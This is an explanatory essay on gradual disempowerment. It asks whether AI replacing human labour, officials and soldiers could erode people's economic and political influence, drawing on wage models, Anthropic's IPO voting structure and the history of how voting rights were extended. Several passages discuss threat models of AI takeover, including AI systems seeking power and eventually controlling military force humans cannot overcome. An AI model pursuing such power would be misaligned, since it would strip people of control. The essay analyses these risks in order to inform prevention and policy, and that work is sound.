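# Gradual disempowerment, and what political campaigns could do about who holds power

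## What does gradual disempowerment mean?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over society's main systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the roles people play in them. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors introduced the term in January 2025. *Position*, the version of their argument published at the machine-learning conference ICML, contrasts gradual disempowerment with the abrupt AI takeovers that safety researchers more often discuss (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and his co-authors think the slow loss could become permanent without anyone having wanted it. That raises the question of what political campaigns, meaning organised efforts to change a law, an institution or a company's conduct, could do about it.

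Public purchasing in Albania offers a small and unfinished example. The country has a virtual minister, an AI system called Diella, which the government presents as a tool against corruption. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wants to use AI in procurement to automate procedures, cut costs and make spending more transparent (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). On 17 November 2026 the government had Diella present a new purchasing model, in which a central body will plan and run purchases for the ministries (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that technology would support every step of the process while humans made the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). He also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni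 (24 ore, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

This isn't foolish, since tenders are slow and open to bribery, and software might help with both. (It may also just move the problem. 24 ore's *OCCRP* relays a report by investigative journalists that the agency that built Diella is under investigation for rigged tenders.) If Rama keeps his promise, Albania will stop short of a handoff, which means leaving decisions to AI systems without checking each one. But suppose the software's recommendations turn out to be good. An official would have to explain the extra cost of overriding one, but would never have to explain approving it. After some years, few people in the building would be able to judge a tender unaided, and officials would still sign off on tenders without affecting the outcome.

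*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, tells a similar story about business. A financial firm deploys AI traders that beat human ones, and its competitors copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. The early adopters feel successful, never disempowered, which is why others follow them.

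### Power, influence and how people lose them

Writers on AI risk usually use "power" to mean anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money or control of a general-purpose technology. Influence is narrower. People have influence over a system to the extent that what they want or do changes what it does.

Some of that influence is explicit, as when citizens vote, workers strike or customers boycott to change something. Implicit influence requires no deliberate effort. A system that needs people's work, taxes, spending or obedience has to keep them able and more or less willing to supply these things, whatever its leaders would prefer. Voters can punish a government whose procurement office wastes their money, and the office's clerks can question a crooked tender, delay it or talk to a journalist. If software replaces the clerks, voters can still punish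 the government, but the clerks' check is gone. The two forms of influence also depend on each other. A strike is deliberate, but it hurts an employer only if the employer needs the work.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but hold a shrinking share of influence, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) pairs their account with an earlier one by the philosopher Adam Bales, who is more careful about what disempowering somebody involves.

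Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), begins with two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. From these he derives three kinds of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is subjection to illegitimate power-over. The word "illegitimate" matters, since a basketball coach who drills a consenting team for the players' own good has power over them without dominating them.
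- **Incapacitation** is losing the power to build a good life: to find food and shelter, form friendships, do something meaningful.
- **Disenfranchisement** happens to humanity as a whole, when humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation.

Relative disempowerment, taken to its limit, is roughly disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Absolute disempowerment adds the incapacitation.

Bales also rejects the inference that people must lose power if AI systems gain it. Power-over is zero-sum, at least in the form of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated. But one person can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth while her patients gain health. More capable AI therefore doesn't weaken anyone by itself, and an argument for disempowerment has to explain how it would. The explanations Bales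 examines mostly involve AI systems that seek power, and he concludes that the most radical outcomes would require extremely strong AI empowerment, for which the case is speculative. In his footnotes he mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that many systems with narrow goals might cumulatively disenfranchise humanity even though none of them aims to. Kulveit and colleagues pursue a similar possibility.

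*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions harmlessly, keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. The paper rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence) and treats the probability of permanent loss as a separate quantity. A surviving humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People could keep formal authority even after losing both. The scale doesn't measure how the remaining influence is divided among people, so a small group might hold nearly all of it even when the score is fairly high.

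Not every loss of control would necessarily be bad. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might flourish under benevolent AI management, or might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they see as worthy descendants. It worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. In plain terms, with the kind of support each one needs:

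1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments broadly serve human interests. This is an empirical claim about the past and present. 80,000 Hours concede wars and pollution, and set against them a larger, richer and longer-lived population.
2. They do so because people steer them explicitly, by voting and spending, and because they run on human labour and thinking. This is empirical too, but it is a claim about causes and harder to test, since no modern society has yet done without human labour.
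3. Systems that rely less on human labour and thinking will serve people less well. This is a prediction.
4. AI systems may outcompete people for key roles, partly because they pursue the directions they are given more ruthlessly, and this may pull the systems further from what people want. Researchers can measure the replacement as it happens. The effect on outcomes is a forecast.
5. When one system stops serving people, others may follow. History supplies evidence here, because powerful economic actors have long influenced governments. How strong the effect would be with advanced AI is a guess.
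6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out. This is a prediction, and calling it an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential) adds a value judgement.

Together, the claims say that human participation keeps these systems serving people's interests, and that the systems will drift away from those interests as AI makes participation unnecessary. Ordinarily, people whom the market fails can turn to the state, and people whom the state fails can turn to the press or to each other. The fifth claim is that the systems would fail together, so people could not rely on one to make up for the failure of another.

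The argument depends mostly on the third claim. A reader can accept that human labour has helped keep governments decent and still think that votes and courts would be enough without it. For example, retired people contribute little labour, and many governments treat them well because they vote. The reply is that pensioners vote in states that still need everybody else's work and taxes, so their treatment is weak evidence about what a state that needs nobody's would do. Resolving this disagreement requires evidence about why states and markets respond to people at all.

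### Where the idea came from

The novelist Samuel Butler voiced the fear that machines might come to rule people as early as 1863. For most of the past two decades, though, researchers pictured the danger as a sudden event. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead imagined society "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure and much worse at pursuing the goals behind them. Police forces that optimise for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, for example, may end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. In his scenario, people notice such problems for a while and choose better measures, but eventually the system grows too complex for human reasoning to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

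Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail at AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what the people they answer to want. Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a different account of gradual harm in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She thinks this can reconcile people who worry about AI's present harms with people who worry about extinction, two groups that have tended to treat their concerns as separate. If she is right, they also have some reason to campaign together.

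The 2025 argument shares the slow build-up but does not require the other two elements, a trigger and AI systems that disobey. People can lose influence without anything collapsing. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals.

By August 2026, the idea was established enough that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treated gradual scenarios as a distinct class and criticised them for assuming that technical progress in AI will continue uninterrupted. The criticism is fair up to a point, because if AI never becomes good enough to replace people in most roles, the fourth claim fails and the rest of the argument does not apply. The idea had reached mainstream news by October 2026, but CBS News still presented it as unfamiliar to most readers in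 *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published on 19 October.

### Takeover, power grab or drift

Three different outcomes could leave most people without power, and they call for different defences.

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. The usual argument is that money, resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. Bales summarises this argument without fully accepting it. Better AI alignment is the obvious protection against a takeover.

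A few people might instead use AI to seize power. In this scenario, called power concentration, AI systems do exactly as they are told, but only a few people control them. Those people gain most of the power while the rest lose theirs. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense even under a single dictator, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. That would be little comfort to everyone else, and better AI alignment could make the dictator's position more secure.

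In gradual disempowerment, executives and ministers hand decisions to AI because doing so benefits them, and eventually they lose control along with everyone else, without anyone having seized power. The early stages can look just like power concentration, since the firms and governments that adopt AI first do gain power from it. A company growing rich on automation could be an early sign of either.

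Gradual disempowerment is also hard to separate cleanly from a takeover, because it may be a stage on the way to one, and a shorter stage than its name suggests. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that talk of fading influence misled readers about the ending, in which AI systems would control military force that humans could not overcome. He thought the states in between were unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano conceded much of this. He had meant influence to include control of armies, and he agreed that a robot takeover might follow the slow phase by something like a year. He had written about the slow phase because he thought it held the last chances to act.

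### Why campaigns matter to the argument

Gradual disempowerment "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme", according to Kulveit, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. If the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions that each make sense, deliberate, organised action is an obvious candidate for a remedy. A firm that keeps people in charge while its rivals automate may go under, but a law that binds all the firms removes that disadvantage, at least within one country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of this kind, including compulsory human oversight and progressive taxes on revenue from AI, though these would need political support to become law.

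Christiano expected "significant populist pushes for reform", but he thought most would be badly aimed because people would sense that something was wrong without being able to say what. He also expected states that slowed AI down to fall behind economically and militarily. A campaign against gradual disempowerment has neither the opponent nor the deadline that a campaign against a would-be dictator often has, and the AI it wants to restrain is making many of its own supporters better off. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates workplace robots, told CBS that many people feel powerless over the problem because solving it takes "a whole-of-society approach".

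If the argument is right, gradual disempowerment gives people a reason to organise but also weakens their means of doing so. Campaigns draw much of their strength from leverage, the harm a group can do by withholding what others need from it, and a strike does no harm to an employer who no longer needs the workers. A campaign that could succeed early on might therefore fail ten years later with the same demands and the same number of supporters.

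## Would people lose economic power if AI did most of the work?

Most people's economic power comes from their wages. A nurse spends what she earns on rent and food, which gives landlords and farmers a reason to supply what she wants. This is a form of implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a stranger who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want his money. He has that money mainly because somebody wants his work.

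Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, at about 60% for more than a century. Economists disagree about how far the labour share has fallen since about 1980, but it came nowhere near collapsing as electricity and computers spread. The two figures measure different things, and some consumer spending comes from pensions and dividends. Still, they describe an economy in which people do most of the producing and buying. If employers stopped needing workers, people would lose their wages, and much of their spending would stop unless they got money some other way.

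### Why firms would replace workers

Kulveit and colleagues expect four pressures to push firms towards AI, including competition and scalability. A firm that keeps people in charge is at a disadvantage when its rivals automate. AI also makes it easier to expand, because a firm can copy an AI system for the price of running it, while each new accountant takes years to train. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way.

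Gaps in regulation also give employers a reason to choose AI over people. Suppose a person and an AI system would each do a job for 100, but the employer owes another 15 in social contributions on the person. The AI system gets the work even if it is no better at the job. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum", which is too strong, since firms must follow liability and data protection law whatever tools they use. But they are right that employers face taxes and minimum wage rules on human labor that don't apply to AI.

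The last pressure is falling investment in human skills, and it can start before the AI is good enough. A law firm that expects software to draft its contracts in five years has little reason to train juniors now, and students have little reason to borrow for law school. The resulting shortage of lawyers then makes the software more necessary. (A shortage would also raise lawyers' pay and tempt some students back, so the damage might be limited if the forecast turned out to be wrong.)

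These pressures explain why firms would automate, but not how automation would affect wages. Earlier machines put many people out of particular jobs but raised wages overall.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that humans can. They break work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, even though it feels easy to people. Machines or people can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier moves up as computing power grows. The tasks are also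 complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another.

Wages then go through three stages:

1. Machines take over the simplest tasks and people move to the rest. Output rises, and because production still needs the human tasks, workers become more valuable. A restaurant that buys a dishwasher can serve more meals, so it needs its cooks more.
2. As the frontier moves up, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Each newly automated task adds less output and sends more people into what remains. Past some point the crowding outweighs the extra output, and wages fall.
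3. Eventually there are more than enough people for the human-only tasks. The surplus workers do jobs that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than the machinery that could replace them.

The third stage begins when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches the threshold. At that point, nearly a tenth of tasks still need a person, and labour receives only one eleventh of national income.

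That example holds capital fixed. In practice, people save and build more machines, which makes workers scarce again, so pay depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate this in four scenarios, each starting from a labour share of 66%.

| Scenario | What happens to tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never reach the end | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
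| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse and then stay flat, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls from about 1.40 to about 0.50, so workers end up with a little over a third of their original pay.

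In the model, wages collapse at full automation however much people save. This result depends on the assumption that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which Korinek and Suh justify by the brain's finite computing capacity. If complexity has no limit and enough tasks are very complex, wages can rise forever. New kinds of job, such as prompt engineering, don't prevent the collapse because they only recombine the same tiny tasks. Scarce resources make the outcome worse for workers. When minerals or similar inputs account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25.

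Korinek and Suh also make simplifying assumptions that matter for power: markets are competitive, automation advances at a pace nobody in the model chooses, and a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. Because this household owns the capital, it gets richer even as its wages collapse. The model therefore predicts how income is divided between labour and capital, but not who owns the capital.

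### A rosier forecast for pay

Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses that he is a member of the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AGI can do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at the same level without holding growth back. In his model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, because growth would stall if that work depended on a fixed number of people. Some supplementary work may be left to people, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

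A worker's pay then depends on the computing power they save. If a machine would need $50,000 of computing a year to match an electrician, no employer will pay an electrician more than $50,000. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power has other uses and costs money, but wages stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo compares the brains of billions of people, at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second each, with a long-run estimate of 10^54 for computers. This is a forecast about the long run. His figure for existing computers is only 10^21, so total computing power would have to grow between ten thousand and ten million times to match all those brains.

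His surprising result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce exactly what they used to. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. In a competitive market, someone would already have taken advantage of that gain, so workers must earn at least their old wage.

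Most of the apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh comes from the models' different starting points. Restrepo starts with an economy that has no computing power, where labour is the only scarce input. Korinek and Suh start with workers whose pay is already higher because they have plenty of machines to work with. Even after their pay collapses, these workers earn no less than they would have earned with no machines at all. Real workers are closer to Korinek and Suh's, since anyone setting up an AGI-free zone would need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails once other scarce resources matter, though he expects the resulting losses to be limited. His prediction that pay will hold up is therefore weaker than his prediction that labour's share will shrink.

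The two models differ on the transition. Korinek and Suh's main model has one kind of worker, so everyone's wage falls together. Restrepo's workers have different skills, and their wages depend on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can suddenly cut one group's pay while another group, whose tasks can't yet be automated, temporarily earns a premium. Restrepo also writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed," so a strike would give workers little leverage.

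### An economy of 100

Suppose ten households share an economy's total income of 100, and all earn the same wage. If the labour share is 60, each household earns 6 from work, and the other 40 goes to whoever owns the capital. If the labour share falls to 10, each household earns only 1 from work, and capital owners receive 90.

| Household | Before (total 100) | After, no growth (total 100) | After, tenfold growth (total 1,000) | Share of all income, before and after |
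|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns no capital | 6 | 1 | 10 | 6%, then 1% |
| Owns an average amount | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10%, then 10% |
| Owns half of all capital | 26 | 46 | 460 | 26%, then 46% |

Without growth, the household that owns no capital loses five sixths of its income, which could mean absolute disempowerment. The household with average capital has the same total income as before, but nine tenths of it now comes from ownership. If the economy grows sixfold, the income of the household without capital returns to 6. That would take about 90 years at 2% annual growth, or about 11 years at 18%. The household would then be as well off as before, but it would be relatively disempowered because it would still receive only 1% of what the economy produces.

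The wages in the tenfold column are generous, because they remain a tenth of a growing economy. In both models, wages stop growing after full automation, so the household without capital would still earn 1 out of 1,000.

A household's share of income also affects what its money can buy. Factories can make more phones as incomes rise, but the supply of land is fixed. If land goes to the highest bidder, a household with 1% of all income will struggle to keep the home it could afford when it had 6%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which AI-run businesses outbid people for energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable in an economy that looks rich. Builders and shops would also have good reason to cater mainly to the household with 46%.

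### Would the income still belong to people?

Human households receive all the income in that example, both before and after. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled how AI could speed up economic growth, uses this point to object to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income comes from capital, which people own and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would probably push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, since firms can make more chips quickly, and the systems would have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the surplus and give it to people. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, but he denies that humanity as a whole would lose it.

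The part about AI wages is open to doubt. Some companies earn far more than their costs despite fierce competition, because they are large or because everyone else already uses them. An AI-run business might do the same, and disguise its own consumption as a business expense to avoid tax. But the main part of the objection still holds, because neither Korinek and Suh's model nor Restrepo's moves capital from people to machines.

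Kulveit doubts that owning a bit of everything through an index fund would protect people during radical technological change, because the firms that come to matter may not be in the index. His co-author David Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading AI companies. Securities law largely reserved investment in such private firms for the wealthy and well connected.

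By late November 2026, two of the three companies were no longer privately held. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that xAI belonged to the rocket company SpaceX, which had gone public in June. OpenAI was still private and had put off its sale, probably until 2027, according to Barmann (2026) in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that ordinary savers may also end up owning Anthropic shares without choosing to, through the index funds in their pension plans.

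The public invested late, though, and on a small scale. Private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares, about 5% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to a fifth of the offering was set aside for individual investors, so they could get roughly 1% of the company at the offer price. But anyone with shares in Amazon or Google already had an indirect stake, because both had invested in Anthropic. Legal barriers of this kind favour the people who are allowed to invest, and this is the concentration Davidson predicts. They don't help AI systems, which can't buy shares in their own right.

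The new shareholders did not get control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to any profit. The company's seven co-founders hold this share through a joint company, and buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9% of the votes. A separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". However, if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, and the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run the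 company more or less indefinitely.

The details of Anthropic's arrangement are unusual, but many companies now sell shares with little voting power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. People can evidently draw a good income from a company with almost no say in what it does.

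Kulveit's reply about nominal owners also separates income from control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Kings once decided much of what happened to the money, but now they decide almost nothing. Kulveit thinks people could come to own an AI-run economy in this sense, collecting an income in principle while others decide how the money is made and used. A reader of the exchange objected that English kings hardly lost power gradually, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a fair point about kings, but Anthropic's shareholders gave up power without a revolution, by accepting a weak vote when they bought their shares. The votes they gave up went to seven founders and the trust, so for now this is evidence of power concentration, not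 of a loss of power to AI systems.

The remaining reply, from Kulveit, is that people who live on capital depend more heavily on the state, because owning something is worth little unless a state enforces the claim. Davidson asked why that would be any truer than today, when shareholders already rely on the courts. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. In the economy of 100, a household with average capital would keep 6 of its 10 if all that capital were confiscated before the labour share fell, but only 1 of its 10 afterwards. A household without capital that lived on government payments would be just as exposed. Davidson's objection therefore works only if governments keep protecting the incomes of people whose labour they no longer need.

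## Do states serve citizens only while they need them?

Most governments do far more for ordinary citizens than they did two centuries ago. Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely because rulers came to need people's taxes, work, military service and cooperation. If they are right, governments would have much less reason to keep doing this once AI supplied the same things.

The thesis draws on *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), in which the sociologist Charles Tilly explained a thousand years of European politics largely by war. Rulers who lost wars tended to lose their states. To win, rulers needed money, men and food, which their subjects had and did not want to give up. Peasants hid grain and merchants moved their money out of reach. Rulers could send soldiers to collect, but soldiers were expensive, so they often bargained instead. A parliament would approve a tax in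 return for some say over how the king spent it. Once states began to conscript whole populations, they had to bargain with those populations too.

But Tilly also described rulers who needed their subjects just as badly and gave them almost nothing. Russia had little trade to tax, so the crown helped landlords tie peasants to the land and took its recruits and revenue by force. Slavery is another example, since owners depended entirely on their slaves. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse and if forcing them is harder than satisfying them. AI could weaken this protection by replacing what people supply and by making force easier.

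### What people supply, and what could replace it

Taxes are the simplest case. Suppose the government takes 30% of the income of 100 that the ten households share. Wages provide 18 of the government's 30 when the labour share is 60%, but only 3 after it falls to 10%. A school system that raised every wage by a tenth would add 1.8 to tax revenue before the fall and 0.3 after it, so a finance minister who thought only about revenue would stop funding schools and turn to power stations. Citizens who own shares would still pay tax in a sense, but the ministry could collect it from a few large companies, whose shareholders can't hide a data centre the way peasants could hide grain.

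Officials supply judgement as well as work. A procurement clerk can delay a crooked tender, and inspectors and prosecutors have some freedom in how they apply a law. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion keeps governments tied to ordinary human values. They also see why a minister might be glad to lose it, because AI systems that work as intended don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on principle.

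*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes automating officials' discretion as one way a free society could become a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to restrain. It also warns of the opposite, an "absent Leviathan" that private groups with powerful AI can ignore. For now, officials can still delay action even when the software is good. The paper cites a trial in which a system correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, yet the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently.

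Soldiers and police matter most, because a ruler falls back on them when everyone else refuses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they limit what a ruler can do in two ways. A government can't treat the population too badly when its troops come from that population, since the troops might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. In Petrograd in early 1917, some troops obeyed orders to fire on crowds, but then regiment after regiment mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Nobody can count on a mutiny. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Beijing protesters in 1989, the authorities jailed him and sent other units. Still, a ruler who depends on human troops has to allow for the possibility that they will refuse.

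A well-aligned automated force would do what its controllers told it to, and AI surveillance might let them break up a protest before it began. No state has such a force yet, and drones still need people to build, maintain and often steer them. Even partial automation could make a large difference, because a ruler who relies on 5,000 technicians instead of 500,000 conscripts can pay them better and watch them far more closely.

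In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites Japan's samurai, who lost their place in society when conscripted peasants with rifles made them obsolete. He suggests that AI could do something similar to nearly everyone, by breaking the link between the size of a country's population and its military and economic strength. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. One difference is that the samurai were replaced by other people, who could make demands of their own.

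### When conceding is cheaper than fighting

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution, even though the poor were likely to use it to tax them. The elite could have offered the poor more money instead, but everyone knew it might take the money back once the danger had passed, since the poor are well organised only in some years. The vote makes the promise believable because it lets the poor set taxes in the quiet years too. The model implies that a constant threat may win people less than an occasional one, because an elite that is always afraid has to keep paying, and the poor can trust it to do so without having the vote.

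A stripped-down version of the bargain fits on one line. Rulers concede when

C < p × L

where C is what the concession costs them, p is the probability of a successful revolt if they refuse, and L is what they would lose in it.

Suppose the rulers own 100. Sharing the vote would cost them 15 in higher taxes, and a successful revolt would cost them 80. If they refuse to share it, there is a 50% chance of a revolt and then a 60% chance that the troops fail to put it down. The probability of a successful revolt, p, is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and refusing costs the rulers 0.3 × 80, or 24, on average. Since that is more than 15, they share the vote.

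Now they automate the security forces, and the chance that these fail drops from 60% to 5%. Refusing costs 0.5 × 0.05 × 80, which is 2. The rulers keep the vote to themselves, although the people are just as angry as before. (If they expected to lose, fewer would revolt, and refusing would cost even less.)

Growth complicates this, because automation could also make the rulers richer. If they became ten times richer, a revolt would cost them 800, so even a 2.5% chance of one would be an expected loss of 20. Paying 15 to keep people quiet would then be worthwhile. Sharing the vote would not, because voters could tax the larger fortune too, which would cost the rulers 150.

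| | Average cost of refusing | Cost of sharing the vote | Cost of a fixed payment | What the rulers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forces | 24 | 15 | 15, but nobody trusts it to last | Share the vote |
| Automated forces | 2 | 15 | 15 | Concede nothing |
| Automated forces, rulers ten times richer | 20 | 150 | 15 | Pay, and keep the vote |

The last row shows a version of relative disempowerment. People receive as much as they would once have gained by voting, but they have no say in whether these benefits continue.

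These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. Without growth, the rulers would keep conceding as long as the automated forces had at least a 37.5% chance of failing, so they would still concede if hackers or disgruntled engineers could easily disable the automated police. The arithmetic also treats rulers as one selfish group deciding whether to grant rights. In a democracy people already have the vote, and someone would have to take it from them. A president who wants to ignore an election result today must wonder whether the army will go along with it. Automated forces would reduce that worry, but only for a president who controlled them, and courts and legislatures might prevent a president from gaining that control.

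### Did rulers concede out of fear or need?

Testing the model on history is hard because unrest and reform affect each other. People may riot because they sense that reform is coming. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tried to get round this by using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat each European country faced. A French revolution could frighten the Belgian elite without Belgian politics having caused it. In two samples of countries covering 1820 to 1938, governments extended the vote more when revolution threatened nearby. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights, as Tilly would expect, and little support for the theory that growing wealth and education did. But revolutions abroad also give reformers ideas and courage, so the results can't show that fear alone led governments to extend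 the vote.

Mass armies also seem to have won people higher taxes on the rich. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), collected top rates of income and inheritance tax for 20 countries over two centuries. Governments that mobilised large armies raised these rates steeply, and much more than other governments did. In the United States, for instance, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. The spread of voting rights didn't have the same effect by itself.

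Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increases mainly to the argument that a state that conscripts poor men to fight should, in fairness, also tax the rich more heavily. That argument weakened when missiles and precise weapons replaced mass armies. This is about the closest history comes to testing what happens when machines take over something the state needed from its citizens. Top tax rates fell, but people in rich democracies that ended conscription kept the vote and most of the welfare state, though those states still needed their work and taxes.

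Schools are a harder case for the dependence thesis. Kulveit and colleagues write that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to invest in schooling. They describe universal public education as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens, citing a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan explains the growth of schooling differently, as a response to civil war. She used primary school enrolment figures for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. In the 12 cases where a civil war took place under an undemocratic government, enrolment had averaged 20% before the war. Within 20 years it was about 11 percentage points higher than would be expected from the trend in countries without such wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schooling in provinces that had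 rebelled.

Paglayan thinks these rulers wanted obedience. Frederick II of Prussia asked for enough teaching to keep country children from stealing and murdering, but not so much that they would run off to the cities and become clerks. Paglayan grants that industry and foreign wars sometimes encouraged schooling, but neither explains the pattern well. England, for example, led the Industrial Revolution but trailed much of Europe in primary education. Her comparison across countries can't firmly establish that civil wars caused schooling to expand, because other upheavals may have come at the same time. The Chilean evidence helps her case.

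So Paglayan's work supports only part of the argument Kulveit and colleagues cite it for. The rulers she studied did spend money on the masses because the masses could hurt them. But they did it to make the next revolt less likely, and hardly as a concession to people whose skills they needed. In the model, schools were a way to lower p. A ruler like Frederick who could lower p more cheaply with AI surveillance or propaganda might not bother with schools.

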